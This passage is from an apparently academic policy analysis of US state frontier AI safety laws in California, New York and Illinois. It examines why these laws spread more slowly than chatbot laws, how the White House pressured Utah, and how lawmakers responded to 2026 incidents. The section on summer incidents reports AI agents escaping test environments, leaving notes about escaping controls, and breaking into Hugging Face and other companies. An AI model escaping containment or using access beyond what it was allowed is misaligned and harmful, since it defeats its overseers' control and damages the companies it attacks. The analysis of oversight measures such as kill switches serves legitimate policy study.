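| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

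California's law lets developers decide which risks are acceptable. It requires them to explain how they set their limits and to follow what they have published, but the state cannot block the release of a model it considers too dangerous. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing such a model.

The penalties are also small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. The laws probably work mostly through publicity and the risk that a company's own documents will embarrass it.

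### Why OpenAI changed its position

Anthropic cautiously approved of SB 1047 and later supported all three laws. OpenAI's position changed more. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 it asked California to accept other governments' frameworks. It then supported the New York and Illinois laws, and in August 2026 it asked California for stricter regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links that request to security failures at OpenAI.

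OpenAI may have come to support state laws because the bills changed. It had objected to a law with a state oversight board and a ban on some releases, and the laws it later supported have neither. Another possible explanation is that it gave up on Congress passing a federal law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard. Matching state laws would give a national company most of what it wanted from a federal law.

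A less flattering explanation is that the largest developers can easily comply with rules that mostly describe what they already do, and that supporting light rules may prevent stricter ones. The companies could have had all of these motives at once. Whatever their reasons, from 2025 on, legislators could answer the claim that the bills would ruin the industry by naming leading companies that supported them.

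### Problems, policies and politics in the three states

In Kingdon's terms, the problem reached legislators by an unusual route, without an accident or a victim. In California, researchers and activists from Wiener's city warned him about it, and from 2025 the companies' test results served as indicators of a growing danger. In the New York State Senate release, the sponsors likewise cited a growing consensus among experts about the "policy window". By the time Illinois voted, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. This was a more concrete warning, but it is unclear whether it influenced any vote there.

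The policy in these laws came largely from AI companies. By August 2024, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had adopted written plans for managing catastrophic risk, and California's SB 1047 would have made such plans mandatory. The state's working group recommended a version that relied on disclosure, SB 53 enacted it, and New York and Illinois adapted the result. Legislators in each round could see from the previous one what a governor would sign. Because the leading developers already had such plans, the laws may have changed their behavior less than the list of duties suggests.

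The political opening differed from state to state:

- **California:** Newsom had publicly promised to act when he vetoed SB 1047. He could hardly reject a lighter bill that followed the advice of his own experts, and by then Anthropic had endorsed it.
- **New York:** The year-end deadline forced Hochul to decide, and California's law gave her a compromise that she could offer to both legislators and companies.
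- **Illinois:** Two large states had already acted and the leading developers were in favor, so a vote for the bill carried little political risk.

### What the three states share

All three states have Democratic governments and professional legislatures with long sessions. A resident AI industry, another explanation often suggested, fits only California well. None of the companies that Brookings names has its headquarters in New York or Illinois. Microsoft is based in Washington State, and the others are based in California or, like Google DeepMind, have a parent company there. The table adds four states that have some of the same features but no law on catastrophic risk.

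| State | Full Democratic control in 2026 | Legislature meets most of the year | Home of a leading frontier developer | Frontier safety law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Massachusetts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New Jersey | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Washington | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Michigan | No | Yes | No | No |

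California, New York and Illinois share Democratic control and long legislative sessions, but these are not enough to produce a law on catastrophic risk, because Massachusetts and New Jersey have both and have not passed one. Democratic control and an AI developer based in the state are not enough either, because Washington has both and no such law.

Size fits better, because the three states with frontier safety laws are the most populous of the 16 that Democrats fully controlled in 2026. If the laws had been scattered among those 16 states at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 560. That figure overstates the pattern's strength, because anyone who tries enough characteristics will eventually find one that fits three states. But size could plausibly matter, since a developer can't easily withdraw from a very large market. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three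 states account for about 40% of the US AI market. Large states also tend to have better-staffed legislatures, so three cases can't show whether market power or staff mattered more.

### How far can three cases support a causal claim?

New York rewrote its bill to match California's, and Illinois modeled its law on both. Without California's law, Hochul would have had no agreed text to fall back on and might have vetoed the RAISE Act. The evidence from the three states is therefore closer to one case and two partial repetitions of it than to three independent cases.

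Kingdon's theory is also easy to fit to any law that has already passed. Every such law must have concerned some problem, contained some policy and had enough political support, so finding all three streams in California, New York and Illinois does little to test the theory. A better test would be to predict, before a vote, which frontier bills will fail because a stream is missing.

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 gives the best available evidence of why one bill failed and the other became law. The state, governor, author and party in power were the same, and the industry was nearly the same, so none of these can explain the difference. At least four things changed within the year: the bill put a lighter burden on companies, Newsom's experts published their report, the companies' test results became more worrying, and Anthropic went from lukewarm to supportive. One pair of bills isn't enough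 to show how much each change mattered. But Newsom had already accepted in his 2024 veto message that the state should act before a catastrophe, so the lighter burden probably mattered more than the new evidence of danger.

In New York, Hochul also accepted the bill's subject but objected to its strength. In both states, the governor's willingness to regulate the industry seems to have limited what became law. That limit can change, since in Illinois Pritzker signed the audit requirement that California's legislators had dropped less than a year earlier.

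## Why have laws on catastrophic risk spread more slowly than laws on chatbots?

In 2025, California and New York passed the first two frontier safety laws and the first two laws on companion chatbots. By July 2026, 14 more states had enacted chatbot laws, but only Illinois had added a frontier safety law. Connecticut had adopted one part of such a law, whistleblower protection.

Legislators introduced chatbot bills in far more states than catastrophic risk bills, and the states where they introduced chatbot bills were more likely to pass one. Chatbot harms have known victims and simple remedies, which probably explains much of the difference in introductions. White House opposition explains some of the difference in passage rates, mostly in Republican-led states. In Democratic-led states, legislators may have seen little to gain from copying California's catastrophic risk law, which already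 applies to the companies they would regulate.

### How policies spread among states

Research on how American states copy one another goes back to the political scientist Jack Walker. Walker, who once supervised an internship program at Michigan's state capital, noticed that lawmakers reviewing a program often asked officials whether other states had a precedent, according to his former student Baumgartner (2006). *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (Walker, 1969) then studied why some states adopt new programs sooner than others. Walker pictured the states as a tree, with a few regional leaders that copy and compete with one another at the center and the other states branching off by region, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Walker*.

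Walker scored states on how readily they adopted 88 policies. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) explain that later researchers doubted one score could describe a state, because the order in which states adopted policies varied so much by subject. Adoption of AI policy also varies by subject. California led on both chatbots and frontier models, but almost none of the states that followed it on chatbots followed it on frontier models.

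Researchers had explained a state's policy choices either by its own politics, economy and population or by its neighbors' choices, and had treated these as competing explanations. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) combined the two. It used event history analysis to estimate how conditions inside and around a state change its odds of adopting a lottery in each year that it doesn't have one. Both mattered for lotteries. When Parinandi and colleagues asked a similar question about early AI laws, they found no detectable effect of having a neighbor with such a law.

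None of this explains why one government would copy another. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate the reasons by studying antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They found evidence for four:

- learning, in which officials watch how a policy works out elsewhere;
- competition, in which they worry about losing business, as when diners can drive to a town that still allows smoking;
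- imitation, in which they copy a larger city in order to resemble it;
- coercion, in which a higher level of government pushes them toward a policy or away from it.

Imitation's effect faded sooner than those of the other mechanisms. Gilardi (2016) reports that scholars broadly agree that policies spread through learning, competition and imitation (which he calls emulation). He does not list coercion, but it is hard to explain state AI laws in 2026 without it.

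States learning from the results of each other's laws can't explain much of why chatbot laws spread faster than frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, just as most legislatures were starting their sessions, so nobody could yet have judged its results. The chatbot laws were almost as new, so there had been little time to judge their results either.

Researchers also expect a policy to spread faster if it is simple, costs little and has a benefit that voters can see. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) reports that the number of states with a policy often follows an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up as many states follow, and slows again among the last few.

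Predicting which policies will succeed is much harder. Connor and Clauset collected 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which eventually became national. They gave a statistical model 40 facts about each one, including its subject and the wealth, ideology and legislative professionalism of the states that adopted it first. The model's predictions were correct about 57% of the time, while always predicting that a policy would not become national would have been correct 52% of the time. This poor result is a reason for caution about after-the-fact explanations of why chatbot laws took off.

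### Two policies that started together

Brennen reports that most of the 14 new chatbot laws build on California's and New York's. They require companies to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to deal with particular dangers, such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The parties disagree about some details, and Republican-backed bills are more likely to include strong rules on age verification and parental oversight.

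The duties in chatbot laws are much easier to explain to legislators than those in a frontier safety bill, which involve model weights, training computation and the risks of models that a company uses only internally.

Cost to the state is a weaker explanation. According to the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026), a frontier safety bill would have cost the state about $105,000 a year, plus a one-time $54,800. Utah would have relied on its existing AI policy office.

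The 14-to-1 gap in enacted laws reflects two differences: chatbot bills appeared in almost four times as many states as frontier model bills, and passed in almost four times as large a share of them. Engine counted chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and 14 of those states (about 41%) passed one. IAPP's tracker listed bills on frontier or general-purpose models in ten states, including New York, which already had a law. Of the other nine, only Illinois (11%) passed a full frontier safety law. The ratio of passage rates is sensitive to small changes because it depends on that one law. It would have halved if Massachusetts had also passed its bill.

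Frontier safety laws may also be spreading at an ordinary pace, and chatbot laws unusually fast. After California passed its consumer privacy law in 2018, similar bills failed everywhere else for two years. Three states adopted frontier safety laws within ten months, which is quick by comparison.

In the simplest S-shaped curve, the ratio of states with a law to states without one grows by the same factor each year. In the 2026 legislative season, that ratio went from 2:48 to 16:34 for chatbot laws and from 2:48 to 3:47 for frontier safety laws. If each ratio grew by the same factor again in 2027, about 42 states would have chatbot laws and four or five would have frontier safety laws. This projection is rough, because two points are too few to fit a curve to and the states that found a chatbot law easiest to pass have presumably already done so. Still, there is no sign in the 2026 numbers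 that frontier safety laws are about to catch up.

### How researchers detect copying

Legislators rarely say where a bill's wording came from, so researchers look for copied sentences. Pham and colleagues sorted 1,804 AI bills by subject and compared them with three model bills, which are templates written for legislators in several states to copy. The human resources company Workday reportedly wrote one. Another, the Online Civil Rights Act, came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that supplies model bills to mostly conservative legislators.

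Pham and colleagues' software split every text into sentences and ignored those under 10 words. For each sentence in the model legislation, it found the closest match in each bill and scored it by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" if at least 10 sentences from the model legislation scored 80% or more. This method would still match a bill that replaced "consumer" with "resident", but would miss one that expressed the same ideas in new words.

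| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

These 25 matches are about 1.4% of the bills. Five of the 12 bills that resembled the Lawyers' Committee's model bill were in Congress, while all those that resembled Workday's or ALEC's were in state legislatures. Pham and colleagues suggest that Workday's model bill lost favor in 2025 partly because of press coverage and opposition from advocates.

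A match shows that two texts are related, but not which came first. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, yet four of the bills that match it date from that year. Some of them probably preceded the model or drew on the same older text. The results also depend on the cutoff for a match, which excluded a Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday's template and included an Oklahoma bill that they had not identified.

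Officials copy policy text more freely when it isn't binding. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, studied the AI guidance that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico had given schools. Oregon published the first of these documents in August 2023. Seventy-eight percent of them cited TeachAI, a nonprofit, and some reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. States that cited other states mostly cited a few early ones, such as Oregon and Washington. The states' priorities weren't related to party control or administrative capacity. Guidance for schools doesn't need a legislative vote or threaten any company, so it may show how fast AI policy can spread when it faces few obstacles.

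None of the three model bills was a frontier safety bill, and Pham and colleagues' data end five months before SB 53 became law. The same method would very likely flag some of the bills that followed SB 53. For example, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines catastrophic risk using California's two thresholds, the same three kinds of conduct in the same order, and nearly the same exclusions.

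### The bills that followed California's

In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call California's influence on frontier bills a "Sacramento effect", after the state capital. They name five states besides Illinois with such bills. None of the five had passed a frontier safety law by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's count that month of three states with such laws.

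| Bill | Party control in 2026 | Relation to the earlier laws | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Democratic | Reproduced California's text | Not law by October 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Divided | Closer to New York's original bill, with an outside auditor | Not law by October 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Republican | Added a plan to protect children | Session ended without a law |
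| Tennessee HB 1898 | Republican | Added a plan to protect children | Session ended without a law |
| Utah HB 286 | Republican | Added a plan to protect children | Stopped in the House |

The last three addressed both catastrophic risk and the danger that chatbots pose to children, as did SB 3261 in Illinois. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* treats these four bills as a trend. Illinois legislators eventually passed a different frontier bill, SB 315, so none of the four became law.

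Michigan's failure to pass its bill is weak evidence about frontier safety in particular, because Michigan has a divided government. By Brennen's count, all 14 of the new chatbot laws passed by July came from states where one party controls both the legislature and the governorship.

### What happened in Utah

Utah's HB 286 is the best-documented of the five bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced it in January 2026. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the Secure AI Project helped shape the bill and that Encode AI supported it. Both groups had sponsored SB 53 in California, and Encode AI had also sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. In Utah, an advocacy group could supply a precedent, whereas the legislators Walker described asked their officials for one.

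Fiefia's bill would have given the largest frontier developers much the same duties as California's law. It would also have required a child protection plan from any of these companies that ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. The bill grouped catastrophic risks and child safety risks under the term "covered risk". A catastrophic risk had to meet California's thresholds for mass harm, while a child safety risk could involve one child.

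Combining catastrophic risk and chatbot safety in one bill let Fiefia cite a victim. He told the House about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had turned to a chatbot for help in ending his life, Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports. Fiefia said the company had rushed the chatbot to market and ignored its own safety protocols. This argument supported both halves of the bill, because each would have required companies to publish a safety plan and follow it.

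Public opinion seemed favorable, though the evidence is weak. In a statewide survey released with the bill, 90% of Utah voters supported requiring AI developers to adopt safety and security protocols to protect children. That question doesn't measure support for the catastrophic risk provisions alone.

On January 27 a House committee voted 8 to 0, with two members absent, to recommend the bill (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5, according to the bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, the full House "circled" the bill, setting it aside without a final vote. A week later the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

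Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reports that the letter gave no legal reason and that the administration offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. White House officials had also urged Fiefia to drop the bill in several conversations over the preceding two weeks. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia later described the message as a one-line memo.

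Utah Public Radio places the letter a few days before the House set the bill aside, but the tracker's dates put it a week after. If the tracker is right, the letter cannot have caused the delay, although the earlier conversations might have. The letter probably did help keep the bill from coming back for a vote. The House returned the bill to the Rules Committee on March 3. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the words that would give it legal force, when the session ended on March 6. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the Senate, but the record shows that it never reached the Senate.

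Fiefia also sponsored HB 438, a bill on companion chatbots, in the same session. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said that members would "for sure" go ahead with HB 438 but would keep studying HB 286, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026). He said he could understand the administration's concern about a state telling the federal government what to do on national security. The House passed the chatbot bill 68 to 1.

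The chatbot bill then failed in the Senate on March 5, by 12 votes to 15. Deseret News (2026) reported that in January Cullimore expected the Senate to support it because it focused on consumer protection. The White House's opposition may explain why the two bills fared differently in the House, but neither became law that session, even though the chatbot bill had sympathetic victims, bipartisan support and no comparable letter against it.

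After opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, and won the seat in November. Many things besides AI affect a primary, but Republican legislators elsewhere can now cite his win as an example. Fiefia's bill would have required whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has since asked Congress for both, according to Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*.

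### Do frontier bills fail for lack of victims?

The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gave legislators a reason to introduce chatbot bills, and catastrophic risk has no equivalent. There must be other obstacles too, because combining the two subjects in one bill was not enough. The combined bills did attract supporters whom a bill about pathogens alone might not have. ParentsRISE!, a group of parents who lost children to online harms, wrote to Utah's leaders that "the risks posed by AI are not hypothetical" and asked them to advance HB 286.

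None of the four combined bills passed, but this is weak evidence against the explanation. Three were in Republican-led states where legislators had reason to fear the White House, and Illinois passed another frontier bill instead. New York and Illinois enacted frontier safety laws even though there had been no victims of an AI catastrophe. Victims seem to matter most when legislators decide whether to write a bill, which would help explain why chatbot bills appeared in 34 states.

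Combining child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill may also have hurt the child safety provisions more than it helped the catastrophic risk provisions. In a December 2025 order, President Trump had told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, and White House adviser David Sacks had said the administration would not push back on them. Fiefia's child protection plan might have benefited from this, but it was in the same bill as the catastrophic risk provisions, and the White House opposed the whole bill.

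### Did federal pressure stop them?

Utah is the clearest case of what Shipan and Volden call coercion, though the White House could use only persuasion and implied threats. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a Model Republic article that sides with the states, reports that the administration also contacted Florida legislators about opposing the AI Bill of Rights that their Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted.

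The pattern of laws partly fits this explanation. In 2026, Republicans fully controlled 23 state governments and Democrats 16. In the first half of the year, eight of the 23 Republican states (35%) and six of the 16 Democratic states (38%) passed a chatbot law, so party made almost no difference. But Democrats control all three states with frontier safety laws. If those three laws were distributed at random among the 39 states, all of them would be in Democratic states about 6% of the time.

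But 13 Democratic-led states have no frontier safety law either, and a Republican White House has much less influence over their legislators. Massachusetts had a bill that reproduced California's text. Connecticut's legislators enacted whistleblower protection and left out the rest. Federal pressure is probably the main reason that no Republican-led state passed a frontier bill in 2026, but it can explain only part of the national pattern.

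Some Republican state lawmakers protested in a joint letter that officials were pushing legislators "in Utah and other states" to abandon bills on the risks of leading AI labs, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). In June, Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed another letter, opposing the proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

### Did AI companies stop them?

Company opposition helped sink California's SB 1047 in 2024, but it does not explain well why bills stalled in 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the laws in New York and Illinois. Meta called SB 53 a "positive step", according to Model Republic, and OpenAI was pleased that California could accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. Fiefia's bill would have let Utah's AI office do much the same and applied to no start-ups, but it still stalled.

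The largest developers didn't publicly oppose the bills, but that doesn't prove the industry was neutral. Companies may have worked against the bills in private. Industry's views also reach the states through Washington, where Sacks, a technology investor, led the White House campaign against state AI laws. Trade groups criticized the Illinois bill, and they speak for many companies too small for these laws to cover.

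Company support can also help laws spread from state to state, as Workday's template shows. OpenAI has said it wants states to adopt compatible rules. If the leading developers promoted California's law in every state capitol, they could become its most effective advocates, although legislators would then have reason to ask whether the law was too weak.

### Does California's law leave other states little to gain?

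California's SB 53 already covers the few companies that Utah or Massachusetts would regulate, and any precautions those companies take under it before releasing a model protect people in Nebraska as much as people in California. Chatbot companies also operate nationwide, but they can limit reminders and crisis messages to users in states that require them, so a teenager in Nebraska gains little from California's chatbot law.

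If legislators reason this way, their bills should focus on what California cannot provide for them. The bills mostly fit this prediction. Connecticut protected employees of frontier developers, Illinois added outside audits, and Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah proposed plans for children. Massachusetts's S 2630, which added the least, did not pass. But sponsors of copied bills often add something of their own to claim credit or satisfy a local group, which would produce the same pattern.

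The reasoning also has a gap, because a state that relies on California's law also relies on California officials to enforce it. Under Utah's bill, companies would have reported safety incidents to Utah's own AI office, and the state's attorney general could have sued a company that broke its promises, but California's law gives Utah neither power.

Legislators in other states had reason to think California's law already protected their residents, but there is little direct evidence that they did think so. In Utah, the speaker's stated objection to the bill was about national security, not redundancy. A belief that such a law would be redundant is still the most plausible explanation for why Democratic-led states with the staff and time to pass one have not done so. A survey of legislators would help settle whether they held this belief.

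### Colorado's law and the states that backed away

Decisions to abandon policies can also spread between governments, and Gilardi notes that researchers can study them in the same way that they study adoption. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination is the main example in AI policy.

The law would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, for instance by assessing a hiring tool's effects before using it. It was the first broad state law of its kind, and legislators elsewhere began to copy it. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it, and other states' versions also failed.

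Colorado's legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May with a much narrower one. The original never took effect, so no state could have learned whether it reduced discrimination. Legislators elsewhere who were considering a copy could see only two years of political trouble, including complaints from businesses, a governor who wanted changes and a federal lawsuit.

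Most of the states' retreat came before the federal government began pressuring them. Governor Youngkin vetoed Virginia's AI bill and Colorado delayed its AI law months before Trump's December 2025 order, and the Justice Department's lawsuit came after the order. Federal pressure then made it harder to revive such laws.

Legislators remained interested in how AI makes decisions about people. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that bills covering many kinds of AI at once had become rarer by early 2026, while bills on a single use, such as health care or pricing, had multiplied. Brennen reports that consumer protection laws kept expanding in the same months that Colorado cut its law back. Narrow laws that legislators could explain in a sentence did better than broad laws with complicated duties.

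Frontier safety laws are somewhere in between. They apply to very few companies, but their duties are hard to explain and their benefits are as hard to see as those of Colorado's law. California's frontier law took effect on schedule, which gives these laws an advantage that Colorado's never had.

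## Which events and pressures change what states prioritize?

AI incidents changed what state officials did in 2026 more visibly than elections, new institutions or federal bills. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during tests, officials responded with letters, subpoenas, a lawsuit, an executive order and several bills. Most of this activity was in California and New York, which already had frontier safety laws. By early December, it had produced no new law. Most legislatures don't meet again until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the incidents will put catastrophic risk on the agenda in states that have ignored it.

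### A warning in April and break-ins in July

Agenda-setting research predicts that experts' warnings will do little on their own, but that a sudden harm with an identifiable victim will draw officials' attention, especially if someone has a proposal ready. Both predictions held in 2026.

In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. This warning had little visible effect on state policy. California's September executive order, which lists the events that prompted it, does not mention the model. But comparing the warning with later events is not a fair test of how much warnings influence states, because many legislatures were finishing their sessions in April and attorneys general had no break-in to investigate.

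In July, two autonomous OpenAI agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Anthropic then reviewed its own models and found that Claude had escaped a test environment and infiltrated three companies (Zimmermann, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, July 31, 2026).

Three days later, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence of the Hugging Face attack (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They wanted all the records, including notes the agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

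None of the 15 states had a frontier safety law, and White House opposition had helped stall a Republican's bill in Utah that winter. The letter shows that Republican officials will confront a leading developer over loss of control once there is something to investigate. It is a weaker sign that they want new laws, because preserving evidence is a first step in enforcing existing ones. Attorneys general can also act year-round, and most legislatures had already adjourned.

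California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, revealed on October 1 that he had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He sued the company in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate monitoring and of obstructing his investigations.

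In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. This defines the problem differently from the way that made loss of control awkward for legislators to raise. A company that skipped precautions is a familiar kind of defendant, with familiar remedies. But Bonta also argues that nearly anything that relies on a computer could be at risk "in a future loss-of-control event".

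Like supporters of chatbot laws after the chatbot lawsuits, supporters of frontier safety laws now have a named victim, a named company and a court that can order that company to hand over internal records. But the victim is itself a technology company, and legislators will respond less to it than to a grieving parent.

### California returns to ideas it had dropped

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, 2026, describes apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. It also describes AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. These incidents resemble the three kinds of conduct in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, and the order presents them as recent events rather than forecasts. It doesn't suggest that any of them came near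 the definition's thresholds for casualties or damage, or indicate how much the models helped the people who wanted bioweapons.

Newsom gave a state agency until November 16 to assess four changes to the law:

- placing outside evaluators inside the labs of large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk reports that companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
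- widening the definition of incidents that companies must report, so that it covers loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones.

The last item implies that California's law, in force since January, may not have clearly required companies to report the incidents that alarmed the governor.

The agency's recommendations went beyond the questions Newsom had asked. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them, and the table compares them with the bill he vetoed in 2024 and the law he signed in 2025.

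| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Required, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Outside checks | Audits of compliance | None | Testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Acceptable risk | No release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Developers set their own limits | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
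| AI that designs its own successor | No limit | No limit | The state could cap its development and use |

Two of the four rows show ideas that legislators proposed in 2024 but left out of the 2025 law. In September, Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the governor was reviving parts of a bill he had rejected. This fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs.

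The last row is new and concerns "recursive self-improvement", such as an AI system designing its own successor without human input. None of the break-ins depended on this, and concern about it came from researchers and the companies themselves. The break-ins seem to have made legislators willing to consider a proposal about a different danger, so the warnings may have mattered, but only once the break-ins had legislators' attention.

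At a California Assembly hearing on October 27, members questioned executives and experts about companies that had lost control of AI agents (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The chair, Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a package of bills as soon as the new session began. Leathley mentions the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but as an example of public concern rather than something legislators cited. Newsom's order refers more generally to people in the industry who want to pace AI development. There is therefore little evidence that the resignation itself influenced any state.

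The new session opened on December 7. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, that Bonta supports. Frontier developers would have to report every month on how they use their computing power. If AI were advancing too fast for security or for developers to stay in control, the state's Office of Emergency Services could:

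- limit frontier research;
- restrict the use of AI to automate that research;
- make developers spend a share of their computing power on reducing risk;
- delay a company's internal use of a new model.

Senator Jerry McNerney, also a Democrat, proposed a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package would also require emergency shutdown plans. No state law in force grants powers close to these.

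### Did the incidents cause this?

Some of California's activity would have happened regardless of recent events. On September 9, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. In a California State Senate release, McNerney, who wrote SB 813, pointed to alarming AI news from that week, but sponsors can connect the latest news to bills that were already passing. Legislators had been working on both bills since 2025, and SB 813 carries out a recommendation from Newsom's earlier expert group.

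Newsom's change of position is better evidence. The same governor vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 and asked for one in 2026, and his order cites the incidents as the reason. But large developers were also objecting less. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both auditing laws, and Leathley reports that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. Newsom also leaves office in January, so his successor will have to handle any fight with the industry.

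Within days, on September 21, New York Governor Kathy Hochul suggested that her state might also need a kill switch for AI (Edwards 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). It was too early to know whether such a requirement works, so this looks like either imitation or two governors reacting to the same news.

The incidents have therefore most clearly affected laws in the two states that had led on the subject. This pattern is consistent with the idea that a focusing event helps most where advocates, staff and draft bills are already in place. But the session calendar alone would produce the same pattern, because most legislatures had finished for the year before the July break-ins.

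Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas ended their 2025 sessions before California passed SB 53 and held no regular session in 2026, so their legislators will have their first regular opportunity to copy it in 2027. *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (Ardary, 2026) reports that Texas legislators filed more than 1,200 bills, some of them on AI, on the first day of filing in November. That count doesn't show which risks will reach a vote.

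The Hugging Face attack will be at least six months old by the time most committees hold hearings, and many events lose public attention sooner than that. Bonta's lawsuit could keep the attack in the news, as the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths did for chatbots, and so could further incidents.

### Elections and campaign money

Elections affect what Kingdon called the politics stream, but his theory gives little reason to expect a campaign to create interest in catastrophic risk. Candidates do better with worries voters already have, such as jobs, electricity bills and children. A new governor is more likely to speed up an existing proposal than to invent one.

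California fits this so far. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He called the expert panel's work a starting point and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". His pledge is specifically about frontier safety, but it came the day after Newsom published the recommendations and mostly endorses them. The election seems to have preserved the state's priorities. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, which suggests that some advocates feared delay.

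New York still legislated on harm to children first. Hochul signed a ban on AI chatbot toys on November 24 and said that AI would be a key topic of her State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). The kill switch is still only an idea, and her address in January will show whether it becomes a proposal.

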